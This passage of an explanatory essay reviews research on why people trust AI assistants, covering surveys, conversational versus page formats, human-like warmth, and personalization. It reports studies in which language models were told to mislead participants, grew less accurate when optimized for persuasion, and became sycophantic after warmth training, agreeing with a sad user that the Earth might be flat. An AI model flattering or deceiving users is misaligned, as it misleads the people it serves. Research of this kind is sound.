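CIP describes its samples as representative of the world, but they seem to include unusually many keen AI users. About 43% of participants used AI for emotional support at least weekly, while one in ten Americans in Pew's February survey used chatbots for that purpose at all. People willing to join an online discussion about AI are probably more comfortable with it than most people. Nationality must also explain some of the difference. Laughlin reports net trust in ChatGPT of 80 in Nigeria and 73 in India, but 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. An international sample would therefore show higher trust than an American one even if both contained the same proportion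 of users.

Morning Consult's brand tracking avoids the wording problem because it asks the same question about every brand. Americans' net trust in ChatGPT is 18, but their net trust in its maker, OpenAI, is only 9, with 32% trusting the company and 23% distrusting it. Some of this gap comes from unfamiliarity, since the 44% who have no opinion of OpenAI pull its score toward zero. The gap between tool and maker looks real but smaller than in CIP's figures.

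A company's reputation can also affect trust in its new products. In the same tracking, 38% of Americans trust Gemini, and the same share trust Meta AI, the assistant from Facebook's parent company. But 30% distrust Meta AI, twice as many as distrust Gemini. Meta AI is also the only brand in the group that most nonusers have an opinion about, and Laughlin thinks this is probably because they know Facebook and Meta. That familiarity could plausibly explain some of the extra distrust too, though Meta AI may just be a worse product. Running a feed doesn't seem to be enough to cause the extra distrust, because Google owns YouTube and fewer people distrust Gemini.

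Americans have more faith in AI companies' ability than in their integrity or benevolence, to use Mayer and colleagues' terms. In Morning Consult's May poll, 31% agreed that the companies make information easier to access, while 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. In Pew's February survey, about six in ten weren't confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

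Trust in the tool is less secure than the 55% suggests, because the maker can change the tool at any time. Forrest Morgeson, a marketing professor who works with ACSI, thinks AI's privacy scores reflect skepticism people learned from social media. If he is right, AI users are starting out more suspicious of the makers than Facebook's early users were.

### Do people act on what chatbots tell them?

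There is much less evidence on reliance, such as whether people follow the advice they get, than on trust. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online crowd workers about how they looked for health information, and 63 of them had used chatbots. Just under half of those 63 followed the chatbot's advice, a lower rate than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media.

But only about a fifth of the chatbot users cross-checked what they were told, also the lowest rate of any source. They may have trusted the answers too much to check them, or they may have asked about minor things or already decided to ignore the advice. With 63 people, the margin of error on the share who followed the advice is about 12 points either way, so the ranking of sources could easily change in a larger sample. Yun and Bickmore also found that trust varied little between sources. On that point Pew's survey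 deserves more weight, because it is more recent, represents all US adults and had 17 times as many respondents.

People who use chatbots for news are more likely than social media users to say they click through to verify the news or find out more about where it came from. Across 27 countries, 9% of people use chatbots for news and 4% of people always or often click through from them to the original source, according to the Reuters Institute. That is roughly four in ten chatbot news users, if their reports are accurate. Fewer than half of these users trust chatbot news, which fits with their checking it.

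People don't always leave the chatbot to check information, though. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable. They may be very skeptical of what they read in a feed, but they rely on the chatbot to decide how skeptical to be.

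## What does a conversation do to trust that a page or post does not?

People ask an assistant about something they want to know at that moment, and the answer fits their question, or seems to. If part of it sounds wrong, they can object and get a reply within seconds. All the replies come in one fluent voice. Someone who reads a health claim in a feed did not ask for it, cannot easily question it and may find strangers disputing it underneath. A page of search results may also contain sources that contradict each other.

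In Penn State's *Q&A*, an interview about why people trust ChatGPT, the media researcher S. Shyam Sundar compares it to a butler, because each message depends on what the user has just typed and what they typed before. He warns that people who ask a specific question tend to assume the answer is specific, when it is often generic. His colleague Yongnam Jung describes focus groups in which people liked having a human conversation with ChatGPT but trusted Google partly for its diverse results, and Wikipedia because anyone can correct a mistake. They were skeptical of ChatGPT because it gave no references, though many assistants now do.

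A conversation can affect trust even if the assistant doesn't sound human or know anything about the user. But most products combine conversation with a humanlike style and personalization, so researchers have to find ways to separate their effects.

### The same words as a page and as a chat

In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of conversation by keeping the text identical and changing only how it was presented. They gave 1,222 people short answers to general knowledge questions. Some read the answers on an encyclopedia page, some watched a chatbot type them out and some heard a voice assistant read them. Half of the answers contained errors, some of which people could spot without outside knowledge. For example, one answer recommended making loud noises near a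 wolf to avoid being noticed.

Participants found information more credible when it came from the chatbot or the voice assistant than from the encyclopedia page. With those two sources, they were also worse at telling accurate answers from faulty ones, although for the chatbot this was clear in only one of the two experiments. Removing the brand names made no difference. But when the researchers asked which sources they trusted in general, participants ranked encyclopedias first. People who say they trust Wikipedia more than ChatGPT can still be less likely to notice ChatGPT's mistakes.

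Participants in these experiments only watched or listened to someone else's exchange and had no chance to object, so the effect came from the look or sound of a conversation. Human-likeness may have contributed. Participants felt more as if they were dealing with an intelligent being when a chatbot or voice assistant gave the answer, and those who felt this more strongly found the information more credible.

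Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, varied the style of the replies instead. They asked 477 people to help test what they said was a new health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a list, and it replied with false information in a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people who got the more conversational version were more likely to find the information credible, even when it was blatantly wrong.

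Liao and Sundar explain this with the "negative machine heuristic", a mental shortcut based on the belief that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgments or detect emotions. This belief makes people wary of a machine's advice, and a chatty reply keeps it from coming to mind. But the belief has little to do with whether ginger treats cancer, so the conversational style removed one reason for doubt without giving users any better reason to believe the answer.

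### Conversation against a written message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested real back-and-forth on a much larger scale. Its three experiments measured how far language models could shift the opinions of 76,977 British adults, each on one of 707 political issues. GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 52% further. That is roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale instead of 7. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

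Giving the models information about the person, such as their earlier opinions, age or politics, made little difference, adding less than half a point on average. But users reveal something about themselves with every reply, and no experiment on dialogue can remove that entirely.

The amount of information mattered more. Models were most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence, and across strategies each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which left room for far more claims than the 200-word written message. At 0.3 points each, 10 to 12 extra claims would account for the conversation's whole advantage. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, but fewer than 10 under other instructions. Extra claims probably explain a good part of the advantage,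 but not all of it.

The difference between a conversation and a page shrinks when both give people much the same facts. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested an article and a chatbot conversation with matched content on registered US voters before the 2024 election. Both warned people about false election rumors and reduced belief in them by similar amounts. The chatbot may have increased people's general trust in elections more than the article did. But only about a tenth of the 5,432 participants were in the article group, so the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

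In a trial on HPV vaccination, parents who read official public health materials were more willing to vaccinate their children 45 days later than parents who talked to a chatbot, according to Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*. Good written material seems able to do much of what a conversation does, at least on a single topic.

None of these results directly measures trust. A good argument may change a person's mind about rent control without making them trust whoever made it any more than before.

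### An advisor that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring trust by having people deal with the same advisor five times. It reports three experiments with 671 US undergraduates and a fourth with 386 adults. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

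The advisor was usually a language model, and the researchers told it which answer to defend. On the first four questions, it defended the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. If its record mattered, participants should have switched to its answer more often when it had been right before. The table shows how many switched in the three student experiments. A dash marks a combination the researchers did not test.

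| Participant's view of the fifth question | Learned the right answer after each question? | Form of advice | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | Conversation | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | Conversation | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure, and correct | Yes | Conversation | 67% | – | 21% |
| Sure, and correct | No | Conversation | 38% | – | 48% |
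| Sure, and correct | Yes | Static hint | 25% | – | 6% |
| Sure, and correct | No | Static hint | 19% | – | 16% |

About 40% of the unsure participants and about 3% of the sure ones would have switched by chance alone. In the groups that were sure and correct, the advisor was defending a wrong answer, regardless of its record.

People took the advisor's record into account only if the researchers told them the right answer after each question. With this feedback, an advisor that had always been right talked 67% of confident people out of a correct answer, while one that had always been wrong did so with 21%. Without feedback, people followed the always-wrong advisor 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

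Most people who use an assistant get no such feedback. They tend to ask about things they don't know, so they have trouble noticing errors. Advice about a diet or a career takes a long time to show results, and those results also depend on many other things. A question about history or a quarrel with a friend may never be settled.

Conversation persuaded the confident participants 42% of the time, while a static hint persuaded them 17% of the time. But the hint only stated which answer was correct and gave no reasons, so the comparison combines the effect of dialogue with the effect of hearing any argument. A written explanation would probably have had a success rate somewhere in between. Participants also learned from feedback which hints to follow, and a good record did not clearly help more in conversation than it did with hints. So there is little sign that talking built a relationship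 in which past accuracy counted for more. Conversation seems mostly to have made each answer more convincing, regardless of how accurate earlier answers had been.

People also relied on the advisor before it had shown that it was accurate. In the fourth experiment, which compared GPT-5 with human advisors and gave everyone feedback, people who disagreed with GPT-5 on the first question switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisors. After GPT-5 had given four right answers, the rate was 90%. That rise could be chance, although a comparison that better balanced true and false answers found a larger one. Evidence of error had a clearer effect. In the first experiment, people who disagreed with an advisor that was right half the time switched to its answer 77% of the time on the first question and 54% on the fourth.

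Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is "lost rather than gained". If that holds outside the laboratory, undeserved trust in assistants could last a long time, because users rarely see the evidence that would reduce it.

Across the five questions in the fourth experiment, people ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with human advisors 65% of the time. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of advisor they had, but 94% of those talking to the model correctly identified it as an AI. The model's messages were about four times as long as the humans'. The human advisors were ordinary participants, and about half the time they had to defend an answer they had rejected. The result therefore doesn't show that people prefer a machine's advice to an expert's.

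Even experts seem to be less persuasive than AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems outdid world championship debaters, even when the debaters chose their issues and did research beforehand. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. The conversations were all in text, which suits a system that can produce detailed arguments faster than anyone can type.

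Jones and colleagues' participants often did not act in line with what they said about the advisor. In the first experiment, people who had learned that it was wrong four times in a row rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them ended up with its answer to the fifth question. Surveys that ask only about trust could therefore understate how far people rely on assistants. Participants also thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception were about equally likely, though the researchers had told the model to mislead them. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, they could not tell a lack of ability from a lack of benevolence.

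People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade, while self-rated expertise made no difference. Flattery was the only tactic in the model's opening message that was associated with successful persuasion. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so people with more at stake might be more careful. The researchers measured beliefs immediately after each conversation, so some people may have changed their minds back later.

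### Checking an answer

Jones and colleagues supplied the feedback themselves. Outside an experiment, users have to look for it. Liao and Sundar tested whether a built-in check would help. Some participants had no way to verify the health assistant's answer, and others saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. The rest had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Some could skip the button, but others had to click it before continuing.

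Trust fell only among people who clicked the icon, and McVerry reports that those who verified were also less likely to accept the false claims. Seeing the icon was not enough, probably because a general warning applies to every answer, true or false, and so gives the user no particular reason to doubt any one of them. Checking produces evidence about the claim itself, which can change the mind of someone whose first impression came from the answer's style.

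People who choose to click may already be more suspicious than people who don't, which could make an optional button look more effective than it is. The required check guards against this, because everyone in that group had to click.

Nearly half of the participants verified the information when they had the choice, well above the fifth or so of chatbot users who cross-checked health answers in Yun and Bickmore's survey. The rate was probably higher because the button takes one click and appears while the user is reading the answer. People who believe they are testing a new product may also check more than they would at home. Even so, about half of the participants saw a false health claim and did not use the button to check it.

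### Does dialogue lead people toward the truth?

Being able to object helps people who know something about the subject. In the experiment with confident participants, those who got no feedback came to accept the model's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false, over the first four questions. When participants got only bare hints, true answers had no such advantage. Some false answers are also hard to defend at any length. For example, a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day is half its tenth-day size on day nine. When Jones and colleagues told the model to argue for day five, it gave up the argument in 54% of conversations.

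This protection depends on the person already being fairly sure of the answer. Using data from all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that arguing for the truth raises the model's success by about 17 percentage points if the person starts 90% confident, but by only about 1 point if they start at 50%. Participants who rejected false answers were still just as likely to follow the advisor on the next question, unless someone confirmed that it had been wrong.

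Conspiracy theories are a harder case, since believers may be very sure of something false. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), whose experiments Linegar and colleagues summarize, found that conversations with a chatbot produced sizable, lasting reductions in such beliefs. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that talking to an AI changed what people believed but did not make them better at spotting misinformation in the long run, so they may still need the chatbot's help with the next false claim.

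Those chatbots argued against false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed theirs to persuade people of an assigned position, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) warns that optimizing AI systems for persuasion could undermine truthfulness. Dialogue seems to make whichever side the model takes more persuasive, though the truth has some advantage when users know enough to push back.

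A chatbot can also win trust by appearing to take no side. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes two studies, with 177 and 58 people, of a chatbot that offered four mainstream and four contrary news summaries about climate change. People with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted it more than other participants did. But the chatbot gave claims that climate change is a hoax the same standing as established science, and Shreya Dubey, who led the research, warns that this kind of balance could legitimize misinformation. In the larger study, the conspiracy believers also spent less time reading the mainstream summaries than the contrary ones.

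### A chat against a forum post

None of these experiments had people scroll through a ranked feed. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, came closest. They showed 405 people the same four health texts, in Polish, as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a post in a discussion forum. Participants rated how credible each text was, from 1 to 5:

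| Format | True texts | False texts |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 |

The format made no clear difference to how credible people found true texts. They found false texts, such as one promoting urine therapy, more credible in a chat than in an article, and more credible still in a forum. Frequent chatbot users rated the chat texts about the same as other people did.

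The forum's lead over the chatbot seems to count against the idea that conversation explains why people trust assistants more than social media. But the forum post carried a username that suggested health expertise, and participants saw only still images. They could not question the chatbot, and they saw the forum post without the dozens of others that would compete for their attention in a feed.

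People may also trust chatbots more simply because chatbots give them better information. Respondents to Pew's health survey rated chatbots as more accurate than social media, but they were not judging the same text in both formats. If the health information they get from chatbots is better than what they see in their feeds, some of the extra trust is deserved.

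## Does sounding human make an assistant more trusted?

Recent experiments suggest that making an assistant seem more human gets people to write more to it and feel closer to it, but does little to increase their trust. Competence affects trust far more. Some people even trust assistants because, unlike humans, they seem to have no side to take and nothing to gain.

### Why people treat software as a person

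In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University argued that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it. In one of Nass's experiments, people who rated a computer's performance on that same computer gave kinder ratings than people who used a different one, as if to be polite to it. People who behave this way generally deny that they would be polite to a machine. The effect may depend partly on novelty. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent replication with ordinary desktop computers that found narrower evidence for it.

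In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of when people are most likely to anthropomorphize, or attribute human traits to something that isn't human. In their theory, people do this more when a thing looks or behaves enough like a person to bring their knowledge of people to mind, when they want to understand or predict it, and when they lack human company. A lonely person wondering why a chatbot has just changed its answer would meet all three conditions.

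Assistants provide many cues for the first condition. They write "I think" and "I'm sorry to hear that", they have names and sometimes voices, and many can refer to earlier conversations. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their perspective and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, although 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious when a survey question raised the idea. Most people seem to react to how a chatbot converses without having much of a theory about its mind.

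### What human-like cues do to trust

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues then tested versions of a chatbot on 2,400 people in six countries. The most human-like version had a name (Alex in English) and a human emoji, varied its response speed, wrote informally and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. After chatting about everyday subjects such as food, participants chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with real incentives.

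People rated the most human-like version 0.39 points more human than the least human-like one on a five-point scale, and they wrote more to it, by 0.25 standard deviations. But they entrusted almost exactly the same number of points to each. The sample was large enough to rule out a difference as small as 0.2 standard deviations. One likely reason is that people didn't see the human-like version as more competent or intelligent. The result may not apply to medical or financial advice, where more is at stake. Three of the four researchers work at Google, which makes its own assistant, and the fourth did this research there.

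The average also combines countries that may differ. In Brazil, human-like design raised the trust people reported. In Japan, reported trust fell when the chatbot had a human-like appearance and informal style but not the warm social manner. But each version had only about 100 users per country, and the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory.

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the qualities that usually come together in a human-like assistant. They had 115 people, mostly students, each complete 18 exchanges with a chatbot whose instructions kept changing. For half of the participants, they varied the chatbot's warmth and competence. For the other half, they varied how well it inferred the user's feelings and how far it claimed to share them. The table shows how ratings on a seven-point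 scale changed when each quality went from its lowest level to its highest.

| Quality | Change in trust | Change in human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.3 | No clear change |
| Warmth | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Inferring the user's feelings | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Expressing shared feelings | No clear change | +0.5 |

Claiming to share people's feelings made a chatbot seem more human but no more trustworthy. Greater competence did increase trust, though it didn't make the chatbot seem more human. These results count against the argument in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) that trust in chatbots, unlike trust in factory automation, is mainly relational and needs little evidence of performance. But competence probably matters less than the table suggests, because the least competent version was deliberately poor and no company would release it.

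Nearly all of the gain from warmth came between the lowest and middle levels. This may explain why adding warmth often has so little effect, since commercial models are already friendly. In two experiments by one research team, described below, participants rated even the "neutral" chatbot above the middle of the warmth scale. Such experiments measure the effect of making a friendly assistant friendlier, so they can't be used to estimate how much people would trust an assistant with no human manner.

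Extra warmth can make an assistant less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in Britain whether a fictional city should approve a flood-protection budget that experts had recommended. An assistant then argued against the experts. The warm version presented the same arguments as the neutral one but added greetings, praise for the user's questions and emojis. When the replies were not tailored to the user, confidence in the experts fell about 7 points less on a 100-point scale with the warm assistant than with the neutral one. Warmth did not detectably change trust.

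The researchers suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade. But the effect of warmth was no longer clear once they adjusted for the length and readability of the answers. The style hardly affected people's decisions. In every version, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant.

Human-like cues can also be unsettling. The review *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) reports that trust and acceptance can fall as human-like sensory cues accumulate, an effect known as the "uncanny valley". In one randomized trial it covers, people disclosed more about themselves in text than in the other modes tested, so a realistic voice may be no better than plain text at getting people to confide.

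### Does warmth stop people from checking?

Trust matters most when an answer is wrong. For *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six factual questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot told some people it was Asian elephants. A warm version of the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Participants could look things up anywhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

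Warmth had no clear effect on checking or accuracy. Checking depended mostly on the person. Of the participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People with more trust in chatbots checked less and were more likely to accept the chatbot's answer, whether it was right or wrong. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so deciding not to check may have led people to report more trust.

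Yazan and colleagues highlight that people agreed more with the warm chatbot when it was wrong. In their model, someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance with the warm one. For right answers, the equivalent figure is about 66%. The first increase is statistically significant and the second narrowly misses, which is not good evidence that they differ. When the researchers analyzed all the answers together, the effect was not statistically significant. Warmth may make people slightly more likely to agree with a chatbot in general, but this experiment does not show that it makes them especially likely to accept mistakes.

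An earlier survey by the same team seems to provide stronger evidence. In *Personality over Precision* (2025), 113 Americans who used both ChatGPT and Google every day rated ChatGPT's trustworthiness at 4.3 out of 5 and its human-likeness at 4.0. Another 60, who used Google daily but ChatGPT less often, gave it 3.5 and 3.0. The daily ChatGPT users were also more willing to say they would prefer it for being human-like even if it gave incorrect or misleading information.

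But the survey can't show that human-likeness causes trust. People who like a product may rate everything about it highly, and regular use could make ChatGPT seem both more human and more reliable. The daily users were just as willing to accept errors in return for ease of use, so human-likeness may not make people especially likely to overlook mistakes.

### Trust in ability and trust in good intentions

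Mao and colleagues measured ability, integrity and benevolence separately, following Mayer and colleagues' scheme. They showed 270 Reddit users a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines with an "AI Assistant" panel on the page. The panel had either a summary alone or a summary, topic tags and a fact-check. Some versions also explained why the assistant had produced its output.

Participants noticed the extra functions, but neither the functions nor the explanation clearly changed any of the three kinds of trust after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Neither feature was a human-like cue, so the experiment does not test whether such cues cause trust.

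Its correlations are more relevant. People who thought the assistant more intelligent trusted it more in all three ways, especially in its ability. Those who saw it as more like a person were more likely to believe it had their interests in mind. After accounting for perceived intelligence, they were no more likely to think it able and not clearly more likely to think it honest. The cause could run in either direction, since feeling that an assistant cares may lead someone to see it as a person. On average, participants rated its ability at 5.4 out of 7 but its human-likeness at only 2.6, so people can consider an assistant able without thinking of it as a person.

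If human-likeness mainly affects whether people believe an assistant means well, it could matter more when they want comfort or an ally than when they want a fact. It could also make them more willing to confide in the assistant, whether or not they trust its facts.

### Warmer models make more mistakes

Warmth may also change an assistant's answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing the content. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies, then tested them with questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

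The original models gave wrong answers between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. When users said they were sad, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. In one example, a user who felt down wrote that the Earth might be flat. The original model corrected the user, while the warm one offered sympathy and agreed.

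Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on a cold, direct version of the same conversations to check whether any retraining would have done the same damage. These models generally made no more mistakes than the originals. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except for the smallest model on one test. The damage therefore doesn't look like a general loss of ability, and a company that relied on standard tests could easily miss it.

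One possible explanation is that people often soften or avoid unwelcome truths when they want to be kind, and a model trained to imitate their kindness may learn to do the same. Simply instructing a model to be warm produced smaller and less consistent drops in accuracy. The researchers suggest that training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, might reduce the problem.

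This experiment measured errors but not users' trust. Kadambi and colleagues found that some warmth raises trust, so the two results imply that a company could make an assistant more trusted and less reliable with the same change. An experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), which Yazan and colleagues summarize, came closer to observing both effects. Participants trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though it gave worse guidance.

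### Trusting a machine because it isn't human

The belief that machines have no feelings or judgment of their own, which underlies Liao and Sundar's "negative machine heuristic", can also make people trust machines more. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites Li's finding that people see algorithmic decisions as less driven by self-interest or bad intentions than human ones. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), many Chinese middle-school students assumed that AI was objective and emotionless. They trusted it with schoolwork because they thought it more capable than they were. One said that if a chatbot contradicted an answer they were unsure of, they would "definitely believe it".

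People look for impartiality in personal matters too. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for health and relationship advice, cites nine participants who considered AI unbiased, neutral, logical or objective, and only two who avoided it because of bias. When a couple quarrels, a friend who knows both partners may take sides. A chatbot has no such loyalties, but it has usually heard only one person's account, so it isn't in a good position to be fair.

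Users also have no easy way to check whether an assistant is impartial. Most users of the voting-advice chatbot in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) thought it presented political parties in a balanced way, and about one in nine saw favoritism. The majority may be right, but people who need advice on how to vote often know little about the parties, so a slanted summary is hard for them to recognize. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites a study by Vicente and colleagues in which people called medical AI objective and impartial even when it reproduced biases from its training data.

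Experiments only partly support the impartiality account. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 participants gave a balanced chatbot an average trust rating of 5.49, compared with 5.17 for one that agreed with them and 4.56 for one that opposed them. Trust in the balanced and agreeing chatbots did not clearly differ, but people trusted both more than the opposing one, so taking a side seems to have reduced trust mainly when the chatbot disagreed with the participant. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), chatbots that used rational reasoning seemed more competent and less risky than those that used emotional reasoning, but the type of reasoning did not affect trust.

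People may want a machine for some tasks and a human manner for others, which would reconcile the two accounts. Reactions to AI interviewers in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) fit this idea. One participant thought bots were well suited to interviews that follow a script, and another hoped they would reduce favoritism toward people who have something in common with the interviewer. But where people expected care, they saw the use of a bot as a lack of interest. One participant took an AI interview to mean that "the company didn't have time to sit down".

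The division is not that neat, however, because the LGBTQ+ participants wanted neutrality in some of the most personal conversations. One considered AI neutral but also doubted that it understood human emotion or behavior. Kadambi and colleagues had people discuss biology, history, healthy living or relationships, and the topic explained little of the difference in ratings. Personal topics mostly strengthened the effects on human-likeness and closeness. But the experiment had only about 14 people per topic in each half, so it could have missed a real effect on trust.

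The two accounts are easier to reconcile if they explain different judgments. A warm manner may suggest that an assistant wants to help, while the fact that it is a machine suggests that it has nothing to gain. Both judgments matter for what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence. An assistant can seem both friendly and disinterested, unless its friendliness starts to look like a sales tactic.

An assistant's maker has something to gain, but users may think about that less while the product shows no sign of it. In *Personality over Precision*, daily Google users liked the absence of ads more than any other feature of ChatGPT's design. If people trust an assistant partly because nobody seems to be selling them anything, ads could damage that trust, however friendly the replies are.

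## What do personalization and a sense of control add?

In recent experiments, personalizing an assistant has had little effect on how much people say they trust it, though it can change what they decide. The feeling that an assistant makes them more capable seems to do more than personalization to keep people using it.

### Personalization the user can see

Feeds and assistants both tailor their output to the user, but users can more easily see why an assistant gave them a particular answer. Suppose someone pauses over a few posts about divorce because a friend is going through one. Their feed may fill with custody lawyers and breakup advice for a week, and they can only guess why. If they tell an assistant about the friend and ask how to help, they can see which of their words led to the answer.

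When an assistant gives people an answer that suits them, they may feel that it listened, because they asked for the answer. A post that suits them equally well may instead make them feel that the platform has been watching them. This is an inference from how the products work, but it would explain why people welcome personalization from an assistant and are bothered by it in a feed.

Stored memory makes an assistant work more like a feed, because the user can't see part of what shapes the answer. Yazan and colleagues point out that ChatGPT and Claude keep information about their users and tailor later answers to it. An assistant that remembers a user's tight budget from March might leave expensive hotels out of a travel plan in June. The user may be glad of that, but can't easily notice that the hotels are missing. Even if the user can read a list of stored memories, the list doesn't show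 which ones shaped a particular answer.

Memories can also be very personal. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT feature that lets people connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories", according to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026). OpenAI's announcement showed two answers to the same question about saving money. Both advised spending less and automating savings, but one presented this advice using the person's salary and location.

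### The same advice with a personal argument

Rahman and colleagues tested whether that kind of presentation changes decisions. They asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and then rank them again. The researchers chose real stocks for which any order was defensible and removed the names. The software assigned the AI one of the six possible orders to argue for, in advance and without regard to the participant.

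The researchers varied style and context separately. In the style versions, the AI matched its manner to the participant's personality, for example by using exclamation marks and emojis with extraverts. In the context versions, it connected every reply to at least one fact about the participant's life, such as their job, age or income. It also drew on their values.

With personal context, 59% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35% without it, and the odds of moving further toward the AI's order roughly doubled. Matching the style had no reliable effect. The sample was fairly small, so the true increase from personal context could plausibly be between about 12 and 36 percentage points.

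Personal context had no detectable effect on how correct, intelligent, likeable or trustworthy people found the AI, although they felt more influenced by it. People whose initial rankings were furthest from the AI's moved the most toward it, though they also had the most room to move, and they judged its advice less correct. People with less investment expertise seemed easier to sway, but this finding comes from an exploratory analysis.

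Every version of the AI received the participant's first ranking and the reasons for it, so even the impersonal version responded to what people had told it about the task. The context versions also received a personal profile, which is roughly what memory adds to a commercial assistant. But participants had just filled in the profile, and every reply included facts from it. An assistant that used its memories without mentioning them might have a different effect.

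The experiment can't show whether people made better or worse decisions, because there was no right answer. The personal facts couldn't have improved the recommendation, because the software had already set it. A 60-year-old engineer could have heard her age and job cited in favor of any of the six orders. Advice based on such facts could well be better, since age and income are sensible things to consider when choosing an investment.

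There is some weak evidence on results outside the laboratory. Rahman and colleagues cite a NerdWallet study in which nearly a third of Americans who had followed financial advice from AI said it had hurt their finances. But the study covers AI advice in general, and people can lose money on good advice too.

### Why studies of personalization disagree

Yazan and colleagues' flood-budget experiment, in which an assistant argued against experts, had a different result. Some versions of the assistant explained the arguments through the participant's work, studies or hobbies. When the tone was neutral, these references made the assistant less persuasive, and confidence in the experts fell about 7 points less on a 100-point scale than it did without them. When the tone was warm, the references didn't make the assistant less persuasive, but the warm assistant that used them was no more persuasive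 than the neutral one that didn't.

The references didn't detectably change people's trust in the assistant or their budget decisions. Decision quality again couldn't be measured, because the researchers deliberately gave neither the experts nor the assistant a correct answer.

The two experiments may disagree because they used different kinds of personal detail. Someone's age affects how long they can leave money invested, but a love of gardening has no bearing on whether a city has overestimated its flood risk. Yazan and colleagues suggest that references like the gardening one diluted the arguments. Personal answers were about 21 words longer, and the effect of the references, like that of warmth, was no longer clear after adjusting for length and readability. Yazan and colleagues also cite research in which people agreed more with AI advice in two of three tasks when its explanations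 matched their own criteria for the decision.

This table compares the two experiments with Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger one on political opinions:

| Experiment | Participants | Personal information | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Earlier opinions, age, politics | Less than half a point more persuasion on a 100-point scale |
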